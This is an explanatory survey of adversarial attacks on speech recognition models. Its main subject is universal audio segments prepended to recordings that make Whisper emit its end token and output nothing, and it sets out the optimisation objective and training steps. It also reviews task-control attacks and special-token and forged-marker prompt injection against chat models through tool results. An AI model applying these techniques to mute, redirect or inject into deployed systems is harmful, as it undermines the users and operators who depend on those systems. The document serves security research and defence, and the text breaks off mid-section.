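# Special tokens as an attack surface in speech models, and how far universal adversarial audio transfers across datasets and tasks

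## What are special tokens, and how does a speech model use them?

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written text. Current systems use neural networks that produce their output one token at a time, where each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokens are words or pieces of words. Others, called special tokens, mark where a transcript begins, which language it is in, which task the model is to perform, or where the output ends. Although speakers never pronounce special tokens, researchers at the University of Cambridge found in 2024 that a short learned sound can trigger the end token, which stops the output when the model predicts it.

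They studied Whisper, which OpenAI published in 2022 with weights anyone can download. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts. Of those, 117,000 hours cover 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours pair speech in other languages with English text, which taught the model to translate into English. Whisper comes in five sizes: tiny (39 million parameters), base (74 million), small (244 million), medium (769 million) and large (1.55 billion). The four smaller sizes also have English-only versions, with ".en" after the name.

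### From a recording to a probability for every token

Software first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second and converts it to a spectrogram, a grid of numbers with time along one side and pitch along the other. Every 10 milliseconds it measures how much energy a 25-millisecond slice of sound carries in each of 80 frequency bands. (The later large-v3 model uses 128 bands, as *Whisper-AuT* (2026) notes.)

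Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. OpenAI's code pads shorter recordings and trims or splits longer ones, so the network always receives 3,000 spectrogram steps. Two convolution layers reduce these to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. The encoder, a stack of Transformer layers, then updates the numbers at each position using all the others, both earlier and later. A sound in the first half second can therefore change how the encoder represents a word spoken 20 seconds later.

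The second half of the network, the decoder, writes the text. At each step it takes the encoder's output and the tokens already in place, and computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, write this as

$$P(y_m = y \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}^*_{<m}) = \mathcal{F}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}^*_{<m}; \theta)_y, \qquad y \in \mathcal{V}$$

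Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the audio, $\mathbf{y}^*_{<m}$ the tokens before position $m$, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary. $\mathcal{F}$ is the whole network, which outputs a list of probabilities that add up to one, and the subscript $y$ selects the entry for one token. Special tokens are in the same list as ordinary ones, so the end token has a probability at every step, just as "the" and "and" do. If the end token has the highest probability, the transcript ends.

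### One decoding sequence

Older speech systems used separate components to detect speech, identify the language and transcribe. Radford and colleagues put all of this into one sequence of tokens. The model card for the smallest version, OpenAI's *whisper tiny*, prints a few such sequences in full. One of them comes from a French recording:

| Position | Token | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
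| 1 | start token | always supplied |
| 2 | language token: French | supplied by the user's software, or predicted |
| 3 | task tag: transcribe | supplied, or predicted |
| 4 | no-timestamps marker | supplied when the user wants plain text, or predicted |
| 5 onwards | "Un vrai travail intéressant va enfin être mené sur ce sujet." | predicted |
| last | end token | predicted |

Whisper has two task tags, one for transcribing a recording in its original language and one for translating it into English. When OpenAI changes only the tag at position 3 for the same French recording, the model switches from transcription to translation and outputs "A very interesting work, we will finally be given on this subject." The translation is clumsy (this is the 39-million-parameter model).

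Software can supply the language token and the task tag to the decoder, or let the model predict them from the audio. Raina and colleagues always supply both, along with the start token, except with their English-only models, which need only the start token because there is no language or task to choose. The model must always generate the end token itself, because nobody knows beforehand how long the transcript will be.

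If the no-timestamps marker is absent, the model also predicts time tokens, which go before and after each stretch of text. There is one for every 20 milliseconds of the window, about 1,500 in all. For an English example that begins "Mr. Quilter is the apostle of the middle classes", OpenAI's model card gives a start time of 0.00 seconds and an end time of 5.44. In this mode the decoder normally produces the time token for 0.00 first, then the first word.

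Radford and colleagues also trained Whisper to predict a no-speech token for windows without any speech. An empty transcript can therefore occur either because the software classifies the window as having no speech or because the decoder predicts the end token before any word. Because the no-speech token proved unreliable alone, OpenAI's procedure for long recordings treats a window as silent only if that token has a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the predicted text is below −1.

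(A note on names. Radford and colleagues call the end token "endoftranscript" in their paper, while the released models call it "endoftext". It is the same token.)

Recordings longer than 30 seconds go through the model window by window. The last time token in one window determines where the next begins, and the software can give the decoder the previous window's text as context. Each window has its own start and end tokens, so an end token ends only that window, not the whole recording. Radford and colleagues added several safeguards because an error in one window can cause errors in the next. If the average log-probability falls below −1, or if the text compresses unusually well, which is a sign that the model is repeating itself, the software decodes the window again, choosing tokens more randomly.

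### Greedy search and beam search

The decoder supplies probabilities, and some rule has to turn them into a text. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back:

$$y_m^* = \arg\max_{y} P(y_m = y \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}^*_{<m})$$

This is fast, but the most probable token at one step can lead to a poor sentence. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts instead. At each step it extends all of them by every plausible next token, scores the results by the product of their token probabilities (in practice the sum of the logarithms) and keeps the best few. Radford and colleagues keep five, and found that this reduces the loops of repeated text that greedy search tends to produce. Raina and colleagues also tested with five beams.

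A sound that barely makes the end token the most probable can succeed under greedy search but fail under beam search. Suppose, for illustration, that at the first step the end token has probability 0.5 and the correct first word 0.4. Greedy search picks the end token and returns nothing. Suppose also that the correct word leads to a ten-token transcript in which each of the other nine tokens has probability 0.98. The whole transcript then has a probability of about 0.33, which is still less than 0.5, so a beam search that compares raw probabilities also returns nothing. But many implementations divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, because longer texts would otherwise always be at a disadvantage. The empty output then scores −0.69 and the transcript −0.11, so beam search returns the transcript.

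### Speech LLMs

Whisper performs the few tasks for which it has tags. A speech LLM joins a speech encoder to a large language model and takes its instructions as ordinary text, for instance "Transcribe the speech." or "Detect the gender of the speaker." It has three parts. The encoder turns audio into a series of vectors, as in Whisper. An adapter then shortens the series and maps it into the form in which the language model represents its own tokens. The language model reads these vectors together with the text prompt and writes an answer. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, summarise the arrangement as

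$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{y}} P(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathrm{Enc}(\mathbf{x}), \mathcal{P})$$

with $\mathrm{Enc}(\mathbf{x})$ for the encoded audio and $\mathcal{P}$ for the prompt. The prompt does the work of Whisper's task tag. What carries over from Whisper is the end token: a language model also stops when it predicts one, and if that prediction comes first, the user gets an empty reply.

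Ma and colleagues tested two such systems. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio contains the encoder of Whisper large-v3. According to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024), its adapter is a pooling layer that merges neighbouring positions in pairs, so each vector represents about 40 milliseconds of sound and a full window produces 750 vectors. Its language model is Qwen-7B, and the full system has 8.2 billion parameters. IBM's Granite-Speech has an encoder of ten Conformer blocks (layers that combine attention with convolution) and an adapter that replaces every 15 vectors with 3. Its language model has about 8 billion parameters, and IBM built the system to transcribe English and translate it into other languages. Only Qwen2-Audio has Whisper's encoder, so a result that holds for both models cannot come from that encoder alone.

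The three-part design is still common, and it often uses Whisper's encoder. *Voxtral* (2025) describes a model from the French company Mistral with an encoder based on Whisper large-v3, an adapter that shortens the encoder's output fourfold, and a language decoder. *Whisper-AuT* lists four other systems and calls Whisper the typical choice of encoder. Alibaba has switched from Whisper's encoder to a new one, which the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) says was trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio.

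### What counts as an attack, and what counts as transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, usually with a change that a person would hardly notice or would mistake for noise. An attacker can alter audio either by superimposing a sound on the speech, which adds the sound's samples to those of the recording, or by prepending a sound, which leaves the recording itself unchanged. Raina and colleagues consider superimposed sounds impractical in real settings because many of them have to play throughout the recording, in sync with it. A prepended sound needs no such alignment and can be played before the speaker starts talking. The short, learned sound that is prepended is called the adversarial segment.

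That last advantage requires the segment to be made before the speech. Early attacks fitted a new sound to each recording, which takes computing time and requires having the recording in advance. A universal sound is one fixed sound meant to work on any recording. Raina and colleagues trace the idea in speech recognition to 2019 work by Neekhara and colleagues, who superimposed the same sound on many different recordings. The attacker tunes the sound on a set of training recordings, then tests it on recordings not used in the tuning.

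Tuning the sound requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and therefore its gradients. The gradients show which direction to change each audio sample to make the wanted token more probable. Ma and colleagues assume this access only while the attacker learns the sound. After that, the attacker can only submit audio to the deployed system and cannot see or edit its prompt. The assumption is easy to meet for Whisper because its weights are public. If a model's weights are secret, the attacker would have to learn the sound on another model and hope that it transfers.

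That hope concerns one form of transfer, the success of a sound under a condition on which nobody tuned it. The word covers four different claims:

- Across datasets, the speech comes from another source, such as television in place of audiobooks.
- Across languages, the sound meets French or Korean after tuning on English alone.
- Across tasks, the task tag or the text prompt asks for something else, say translation in place of transcription.
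- Across models, the sound goes into a network that supplied no gradients for it.

Success in one of these implies little about the others, and a single experiment can mix them. If a sound learned for transcription on English audiobooks is added to the start of French recordings that Whisper has to translate, the dataset, language and task all change, so any of those changes could explain a failure. New recordings from the same dataset are a weaker test than any of the four, because they show only that the sound is universal within one kind of speech. Most of the headline figures in this field come from such tests.

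### Measures and test recordings

Three measures recur. The mute rate is the percentage of test recordings for which the output is empty. (Ma and colleagues also count outputs that consist only of spaces or line breaks, and report that this makes little difference.) The average output length is the mean number of words that the model writes per recording. The word error rate compares the output with a reference transcript:

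$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the reference}} \times 100\%$$

In a hypothetical test, a speech model transcribes four recordings of ten words each, with an adversarial segment added to the start of each recording. Three outputs are empty. The fourth has six words, five right and one wrong, and is missing the other four words of the reference. The mute rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The average output length is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5 words. There are 34 deletions and one substitution in 40 words, which gives a word error rate of 87.5%.

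A model that outputs nothing has a word error rate of exactly 100%, because every word in the reference counts as a deletion. A model that invents text can also reach 100% or more through insertions, and OpenAI's card for Whisper tiny lists 141% on one test set with no attack involved. A high word error rate is therefore evidence of muting only when nearly all the errors are deletions, so Raina and colleagues report deletions, insertions and substitutions separately. For that breakdown, their reference is the model's output without the attack, whereas most studies use a human transcript. Before counting errors, researchers usually run both texts through a normaliser that removes punctuation and filler words and standardises spellings and numbers, so that "ten thousand dollars" and "$10,000" count as the same.

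The test recordings come from five public or licensed collections. Their average transcript lengths help in interpreting the results, because an average output of five words is more than half of a nine-word transcript but only a fifth of a twenty-five-word one.

| Dataset | What it holds | Average transcript |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | English audiobooks, nearly 1,000 hours; the test part used here has 2,939 recordings (5.1 hours) | about 18 words |
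| TED-LIUM 3 | English TED talks; 1,155 test recordings (2.6 hours) | 24.4 words |
| MGB | BBC television of many genres, from four channels | 8.9 words |
| Artie Bias | Part of Mozilla's Common Voice, assembled to detect demographic bias; 1,712 test recordings (2.4 hours) | 8.6 words |
| FLEURS | Parallel speech in 102 languages, about 12 hours for each | 14.7 words (Korean) to 25.3 (French) |

Both Cambridge studies train their general muting sounds on one part of LibriSpeech and test them on another, then use TED-LIUM, MGB and Artie Bias to measure transfer across datasets. These datasets differ in subject and difficulty. Without any attack, Whisper medium has a word error rate of 5.6% on the LibriSpeech test part, 6.7% on Artie Bias and 12.3% on MGB. A fifth dataset, FLEURS, is the only one that includes languages other than English.

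## Why can a control token be triggered by sound?

The usual explanation has three steps. First, special tokens compete with words in a single output distribution, which the audio influences. Second, the end token has to be selected only once to remove an entire transcript. Third, because nobody pronounces the end token, training doesn't determine which strange sounds might trigger it. The evidence for the first two steps is good, but the third explains less than it seems to.

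### Words and special tokens compete for the same place

At each step Whisper's decoder condenses the audio and the text so far into one vector $\mathbf{q}$, which has 384 numbers in the tiny model and 1,024 in medium. The model also stores a vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ for every token $j$ in its vocabulary. As Raina and colleagues set out, the score of a token (its logit) is the product of the two vectors, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

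$$\ell_j = \mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{q}, \qquad P(j) = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_{i} e^{\ell_i}}$$

The same formula gives the probability of the end token and of an ordinary word such as "the". Since $\mathbf{q}$ depends on the audio, anyone who supplies the audio can try to push $\mathbf{q}$ towards the end token's vector, which would raise that token's probability and lower the total probability of the words by the same amount.

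The software around the network does treat special tokens differently, which limits the argument. An older copy of OpenAI's decoding code, Hugging Face's *sovits5.0 / whisper /decoding.py*, sets the scores of some tokens to minus infinity before it picks one. By default it does this to the end token at the first position after the supplied tokens, apparently to prevent blank transcripts. This doesn't stop muting in the default mode, because the first position always goes to a time token and the end token is allowed again at the next position, where the first word belongs. The rule hinders an attacker only when the user turns timestamps off, because the model must then write at least one other token before it can stop.

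### One wrong prediction is enough

Suppose someone says "the train leaves at noon". The table gives invented scores for the first word's position, using a vocabulary of four tokens. The adversarial segment adds 10 to the end token's score and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| Token | Score without the segment | Probability | Score with the segment | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9 | 95.1% | 9 | 11.8% |
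| "a" | 6 | 4.7% | 6 | 0.6% |
| "thank" | 2 | 0.09% | 2 | 0.01% |
| end token | 1 | 0.03% | 11 | 87.6% |

Greedy search now returns an empty transcript. The model never reaches "train", "leaves", "at" or "noon", however clearly the speaker said them. Any addition above 8 would have had the same effect.

Now suppose the attacker wants the output "thank you". The segment has to lift "thank" above "the" at the first position and "you" above every alternative at the second. It must then make the end token win at the third, although the recording still contains five words that the model has not transcribed. For a chosen text of $K$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_K$, followed by the end token as $z_{K+1}$, the probability is a product of $K+1$ factors:

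$$P(\text{chosen text}) = \prod_{m=1}^{K+1} P(z_m \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \oplus \mathbf{x},\, \mathbf{y}_0^*,\, z_{<m})$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{x}} \oplus \mathbf{x}$ is the recording with the segment in front and $\mathbf{y}_0^*$ stands for the supplied tokens. Muting is the case $K = 0$, with a single factor. If every factor were 0.95, muting would have a probability of 95%, "thank you" 86% and a ten-token sentence 57%. (In practice the factors differ. Once the decoder has written "to be or not", it needs little help from the audio to continue with "to be".)

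Experiments on an older model agree with the general pattern. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) learned four-second sounds that they placed before English audiobook recordings. They used a "Listen, Attend and Spell" (LAS) model, which, like Whisper, has an encoder and a decoder and predicts an end token. For each of several target texts, they measured how often the model output exactly that text on the two LibriSpeech test sets, "clean" and "other".

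| Target text | Success, clean | Success, other |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| "hello" | 99.8% | 100% |
| "thank you" | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| "carpe diem" | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| "to be or not to be" | 66.9% | 71.8% |
| "to be or not to be that is the question" | 1.6% | 2.0% |

A 26-word sentence about Sisyphus never succeeded. Length is not the only factor, since "carpe diem" did worse than "thank you", which also has two words. Lu and colleagues attribute that to its rarer words, but their model had a vocabulary of only about 1,000 word pieces, so rare words probably also took more predictions.

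The success rates for "hello" and "thank you" are no lower than for the empty text, so two or three predictions were as easy to control as one. Only loudness differed, with the sound for the empty text peaking at about 1/35 of the recording's peak amplitude and the sound for "hello" at about 1/15. This is weak evidence that muting is easier, because training put no real limit on loudness and did nothing to keep the sounds quiet.

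### A token without a sound

A word like "zoo" sounds roughly alike in thousands of training recordings, which ties its vector to a particular sound. The end token has no such sound, so Raina and colleagues describe their learned segment as an acoustic realisation of it. On this view, training did little to constrain which sounds evoke the token, and the attacker exploits that. They also compare token vectors to argue that each Whisper model needs its own segment.

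Training does, however, tie the end token to a match between the audio and the text already written. Every window that contains speech trains the model not to emit the end token before the first word, and the end of every transcript trains it to emit the token once it has transcribed everything in the window. Windows without speech do not train it as directly to emit the end token first, because they have the no-speech token. A segment might therefore mute the model by making it behave as if nothing were left to transcribe. In an example that Lu and colleagues plotted, the LAS decoder attended only to the disturbed beginning of the recording, wrote the target text and stopped.

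Training doesn't specify how the model should respond to noises that occur in no recording. This is true even for ordinary words, since nobody taught the model which artificial noises are not "hello". Lu and colleagues heard something phonetically similar to the target in their learned sounds, so an attacker who wants a word can at least borrow from natural speech. The success of the empty target suggests that an attack can work without a natural sound to borrow from, but it doesn't show that the lack of one makes the attack possible.

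### Predicted and supplied tokens

A sound can trigger only a token that the model predicts, not replace one that the software has supplied. The copy of the code on Hugging Face divides the two kinds of token as follows.

| Special token | Who chooses it | What a sound can change |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | software | nothing |
| Task tag | software; "transcribe" unless the user asks for translation | only how the model responds to the tag |
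| Language token | the user, or else the model in a separate step where only language tokens compete | the language, if the user has not set it |
| No-speech token | nobody; the software reads its probability but never outputs it | whether the software treats the window as silent |
| End token | the model | where the transcript stops |

The task tag is a slightly odd case, because Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to predict it, yet OpenAI's code normally writes it in from the user's settings. An attacker who wants English text from a French recording therefore cannot turn the "transcribe" tag into "translate". What the attacker can look for is a segment that makes the model behave as if the tag were different:

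$$P(\mathbf{y} \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \oplus \mathbf{x},\, \text{transcribe}) \approx P(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x},\, \text{translate})$$

This is task control, meaning that the model performs a task other than the one its tag or prompt sets, even though the decoder's input still contains the correct tag. In one respect it is harder than muting, because nearly every word of the output has to change. The decoder may contribute to that change, since each English word it writes makes another English word more likely.

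In a speech LLM, likewise, a sound can trigger the end token but cannot replace the prompt.

### Special tokens in text models

Chat models use special tokens to mark where the system's instructions, a user's message or the result from a software tool begins and ends. An attacker needs only to type a marker's published spelling to forge it, because the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) converts that text into the real special token. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested this on the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models, and it worked on all of them. The setting that developers usually recommend as a defense still left 56.6% of the tokenizers vulnerable, because it covers only tokens that the publisher has flagged as special, and publishers often leave out the markers for tool results and reasoning.

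The attack can crash servers as well as mislead a model. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues described causing such crashes by typing the markers for an image or a video into a message that contained neither. They blame the mixing of control and data in one stream and compare the attack to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

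Yang and colleagues prevented users' text from producing special tokens by removing the markers' spellings from the tokenizer that handles it. Simpler filters search for the spellings and delete or replace them. Those filters stopped all 16,415 altered spellings in the tests, though they also damage messages that contain a marker for a legitimate reason. Neither defense works for audio, because Whisper's encoder turns any waveform into vectors without a tokenizer, and nobody can list the waveforms that should be forbidden. A muting segment also makes the model produce a special token as output, rather than putting one into its input as a typed marker does.

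Some attacks on text models are closer to the audio case because they work without the real special token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious instructions in tool results, wrapped them in forged markers, and compared encoding the same characters as real special tokens or as ordinary word pieces. Using ordinary pieces lowered the attack's success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families, but by only 8 points on Qwen3-8B, which recognised the forged turn from its text. On three of the four families, the paper also found ordinary tokens whose vectors lie close to those of the special tokens, and on Llama-3.1 substituting such a token restored the attack. Yang and colleagues similarly found that, when the prompt contained no other defence, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with real special tokens and 92.8% without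 them. A text model can therefore respond as if a special token were present when it is not, and in such cases a guarantee about the tokenizer helps much less.

### Universal attacks before Whisper

Universal sounds also work against recognisers without special tokens, so such tokens cannot be the sole cause of the weakness. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a CTC model. Such a model assigns a character or a blank to every short slice of audio and needs no end token, because its output ends when the audio does. A single quiet sound of about nine seconds, added to the speech, changed more than half of the characters in the transcript for 89% of recordings not used in training. The same sound did this for 42% of recordings on a WaveNet recogniser that had not been used to train the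 sound, and a louder one did so for 63%.

However, they wanted any wrong transcript rather than a particular one. Lu and colleagues show how much this difference matters. Besides LAS, they tested a CTC model and an RNN-T, which moves through the audio in time order and emits words as it goes. All three had the same type of encoder and about ten million parameters. The table gives success rates for four-second prepended sounds on the clean and the other test set.

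| Recogniser | Empty transcript | "thank you" |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | 99.5% / 99.4% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| RNN-T | 41.2% / 47.4% | 35.7% / 37.8% |
| CTC | 1.3% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 0.1% |

Although the CTC model's output was very hard to control, its word error rate rose above 100% when Lu and colleagues tried only to cause arbitrary errors with a superimposed sound, as in 2019.

These results also contradict a claim by Raina and colleagues, who call muting an objective that nobody had considered before. Three years earlier, Lu and colleagues had trained a universal sound that is prepended to speech to make a model output an empty transcript. Raina and colleagues' new contribution in 2024 was to mute Whisper, a much larger model, with a 0.64-second sound under a strict loudness limit.

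The comparison of the three recognisers still supports the one-step argument. To return nothing, a CTC model must choose the blank for every slice of the recording, while LAS only has to predict its end token. Even the output "thank you" depends on that token, since without it LAS would go on to transcribe the speaker. But Lu and colleagues attribute LAS's vulnerability to its attention mechanism, which lets the decoder ignore most of the recording. LAS has both an end token and attention, and the other two recognisers have neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

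Newer systems can also be attacked without targeting a special token. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses an autoencoder to compress speech, adds one fixed disturbance to the compressed form, and reconstructs the audio. People can still understand the result, but four commercial recognition services and two recognisers based on large language models mistranscribed more than 75% of it, even though the disturbance was learned on a different model. The tool is designed only to cause wrong transcripts and doesn't use an end token.

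Special tokens therefore look more like an easy target than a new weakness. The end token is the same for every recording in every language, and the attacker needs no transcript to target it. LAS already had an end token before Whisper existed. Task control is newer and became possible because one model now does several jobs, whereas no sound can make a recogniser that only transcribes English translate.

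A direct test would train two adversarial audio segments on one Whisper model, with the same length and loudness limit. One would make the model predict the end token at the first word's position, and the other would make it predict a common word there. If the word were just as easy to trigger, the end token would matter only because it stops the transcription. The closest comparison so far is between "hello" and the empty text on LAS, but the "hello" attack also had to produce an end token to succeed.

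## How is a sound learned that stops a model from transcribing?

To mute Whisper, Raina and colleagues optimise the samples of a short sound while keeping the model's weights fixed. They adjust the sound until the model predicts the end token first for almost any recording that follows. With 0.64 seconds of faint noise, they muted between 97.8% and 99.7% of new audiobook recordings, depending on the model.

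### The objective

For a single recording, the attacker wants the end token to be as probable as possible at the first position. A universal segment has to achieve this for many recordings at once, so the training adds up the logarithm of that probability over $J$ recordings:

$$\hat{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} = \arg\max_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log P(y_1 = \text{eot} \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \oplus \mathbf{x}^{(j)},\, \mathbf{y}_0^*) \qquad \text{with } |\tilde{x}_t| \le 0.02 \text{ for every sample } t$$

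Here eot is the end token, $\mathbf{x}^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th training recording and $\mathbf{y}_0^*$ is the supplied tokens. Raina and colleagues write a product of probabilities, which the same segment maximizes. The logarithm gives most weight to recordings where the end token is still unlikely. A recording with an end-token probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6 to the sum, while one with 0.9 contributes only −0.1, so further improvement on recordings that the segment already mutes adds little.

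The condition on the right limits loudness. Audio samples range from −1 to 1, so 0.02 is 2% of the maximum amplitude, or 34 decibels below it. At 16,000 samples per second, 0.64 seconds comes to 10,240 values, and the training can change nothing else. It runs like this:

1. Fill the segment with random values.
2. Place it before a few training recordings and run Whisper as far as the first predicted token.
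3. Compute the gradient of the end token's log-probability with respect to the 10,240 values.
4. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the probability.
5. Cut any value beyond ±0.02 back to the limit, then return to step 2 with the next recordings.

Raina and colleagues trained the segments on 2,864 recordings (5.3 hours) from the development part of LibriSpeech. Training on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip took about half an hour for Whisper tiny and 8.4 hours for medium. Longer training made the segments stronger, and the researchers saw no overfitting, which they attributed to the small number of values being learned.

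The segment covers all frequencies fairly evenly in a spectrogram and has less power than speech. Raina and colleagues conclude that a listener would mistake it for static, but they report no listening test.

### Results on eight Whisper models

They learned a separate segment for each model and tested it on the 2,939 recordings in the LibriSpeech test set. The two right-hand columns cover only the recordings that the segment failed to mute.

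| Model | Mute rate | Failures: words without the segment | Failures: words with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 99.7% | 78.5 | 16.1 |
| tiny | 99.6% | 74.6 | 11.0 |
| base.en | 99.0% | 50.4 | 19.4 |
| base | 99.5% | 60.2 | 11.4 |
| small.en | 98.6% | 31.4 | 10.5 |
| small | 98.7% | 38.7 | 11.7 |
| medium.en | 99.5% | 64.8 | 18.9 |
| medium | 97.8% | 43.2 | 25.0 |

Without a segment, the mute rate is 0% for every model, and the average transcript has 17 or 18 words. A random sound in place of the segment has no effect. These rates are for decoding with a beam search of five beams.

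The outcome depends on the random values in step 1. Raina and colleagues had to run the training from two random starts to get a strong enough segment for base, and from three for base.en. They don't give the rates of the weaker segments. The table therefore shows a selected segment for each of these two models, and a single attempt could do worse. This does little to reduce the danger, since an attacker can also keep trying, but the method is less dependable than the rates suggest.

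Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, repeated the experiment independently on tiny.en and small.en. They learned their sounds on 500 recordings of TED talks and tested them on 250 others. With the original length and loudness limit, the sounds muted 100% of the test recordings on tiny.en and 95.4% on small.en. Random sounds never muted a recording, even at full amplitude, fifty times the limit. Most of their figures come from a single run, though, and results vary between runs. Two experiments with the same listed settings for tiny.en gave mute rates of 80.4% and 99.5%.

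### Shorter and quieter segments

The 0.02 limit turns out to be generous for small models. Wong and Shen cut it to 0.005 and still muted 100% of recordings on tiny.en and 97.9% on small.en. At 0.0025 the rates fell to 74.2% and 9.4%, and at 0.00125 almost nothing remained. They then kept the limit at 0.005 and varied the length:

| Length | tiny.en | small.en |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 s | 21.6% | 4.0% |
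| 0.3 s | 37.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.4 s | 80.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 s | 100% | 73.7% |
| 0.64 s | 100% | 95.4% |
| 1.0 s | 100% | 100% |

The dip for small.en at 0.5 seconds is probably noise from a single run, because a longer segment can do anything a shorter one can, except start right next to the speech.

Raina and colleagues ran similar tests on all eight models. As they shortened the segment, the mute rate fell faster for larger models, and much faster for multilingual models than for their English-only counterparts. At the shortest length, the rate was close to zero for every multilingual model. (The paper gives this length as "16-seconds", which must mean 0.16 seconds.) Lowering the amplitude had a similar but less regular effect. They suggest that larger and multilingual models are harder to attack because they had more training data. That could explain the difference between multilingual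 and English-only models, but not the effect of size, since OpenAI trained all the multilingual sizes on the same data.

Wong and Shen also tried a looser objective, which rewards the end token at any of the first few positions and so accepts a transcript of a word or two. The results were mixed, though they call them promising. With 0.3-second segments on tiny.en, it raised the mute rate from 37.6% to 87.6%. With a 0.64-second segment limited to 0.0025, it lowered the rate from 74.2% to 43.2%, and on small.en the training never converged.

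### Recordings that escape

The recordings that Whisper still transcribes are longer than average, as the first table shows. Even when the segment fails to mute the model, it usually removes most of the text. For tiny, these transcripts shrink from an average of 74.6 words to 11.0. Their word error rate against the model's normal output is 88.4%, and 85.4 points of that are deletions, so very few of the errors are added or changed words. For medium, 25.0 of 43.2 words remain, and deletions account for 43.8 of the 50.8 points. Raina and colleagues conclude that the attack has difficulty only with longer speech.

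Whisper's 30-second window may be responsible for some of these failures. This is an inference, because Raina and colleagues don't discuss the window and report word counts without durations. The segment is only at the start of the first window. Anything after the first 29.36 seconds of a recording goes into a second window with no segment in front, and Whisper should transcribe that part as usual. Speakers in the test part average about 2.85 words per second, so a full window holds about 84 words. Tiny's failures average 74.6 words, which is close to that. The 11 words that are still transcribed would come from the last four seconds of a 33-second recording.

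However, the window can't explain most of the attack's failures on the larger models. All eight models were tested on the same recordings, and the attack should fail on an overlong recording whichever model transcribes it. With tiny.en, the attack failed on only 0.3% of recordings, or about nine, so no more than about nine can be overlong. With medium, it failed on about 65.

The same calculation suggests that length may not matter for small.en. That model failed on about 41 recordings, with an average of 31.4 words. If nine of them were overlong and averaged 78.5 words, like tiny.en's failures, the other 32 would average about 18 words, which is normal for this dataset. For medium, the remaining failures would still average about 38 words, so length does seem to matter there. A list of the failed recordings with their durations would settle the question.

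### Which part of the audio decides the first token?

To see what the model responds to, Raina and colleagues measured saliency. This is the size of the gradient of the chosen token's probability with respect to one part of the audio. For the segment and the first token,

$$\tilde{s} = \left\lVert \nabla_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}\, P(\tilde{y}_1^* \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \oplus \mathbf{x},\, \mathbf{y}_0^*) \right\rVert_2$$

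where $\tilde{y}_1^*$ is the token that the model chose. The saliency of the speech is the same quantity with the gradient taken over $\mathbf{x}$. A high value means that a tiny change to that stretch of audio could change the probability a lot.

| Model | Muted: segment | Muted: speech | Not muted: segment | Not muted: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 617 | 1.12 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| tiny | 835 | 4.80 | 101 | 192 |
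| base.en | 3,527 | 6.05 | 343 | 91.8 |
| base | 4,946 | 13.9 | 483 | 509 |
| small.en | 4,339 | 26.6 | 727 | 375 |
| small | 3,502 | 23.1 | 447 | 356 |
| medium.en | 3,205 | 123 | 114 | 812 |
| medium | 3,371 | 143 | 314 | 803 |

When muting succeeds, the segment dominates in every model, by a factor of 174 in the tiny model and 24 in the medium model. This fits the behavior of the 2021 LAS model, whose decoder attended only to the disturbed beginning of the recording.

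Raina and colleagues add that when muting fails, the speech has higher saliency than the adversarial segment. Their main text supports this with results from tiny and medium, but their appendix shows that it holds clearly for only three of the eight models. In tiny.en and base the two saliencies are almost equal, and in base.en, small.en and small the segment's is still higher even though the model transcribes the speech. The averages for failures are also unreliable. Muting failed on only about a dozen recordings for tiny, and their average speech saliency of 192 has a standard deviation of 517.

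Saliency shows where the first token is sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't show what the model takes the segment to be.

### An end token in sound, or an imitation of silence?

Raina and colleagues view their segment as an acoustic form of the end token. Another possibility is that the segment imitates the absence of speech, so the model behaves as it would for an empty room. A better speech detector might help defend against an imitation of silence, but not against a sound that triggers the end token directly.

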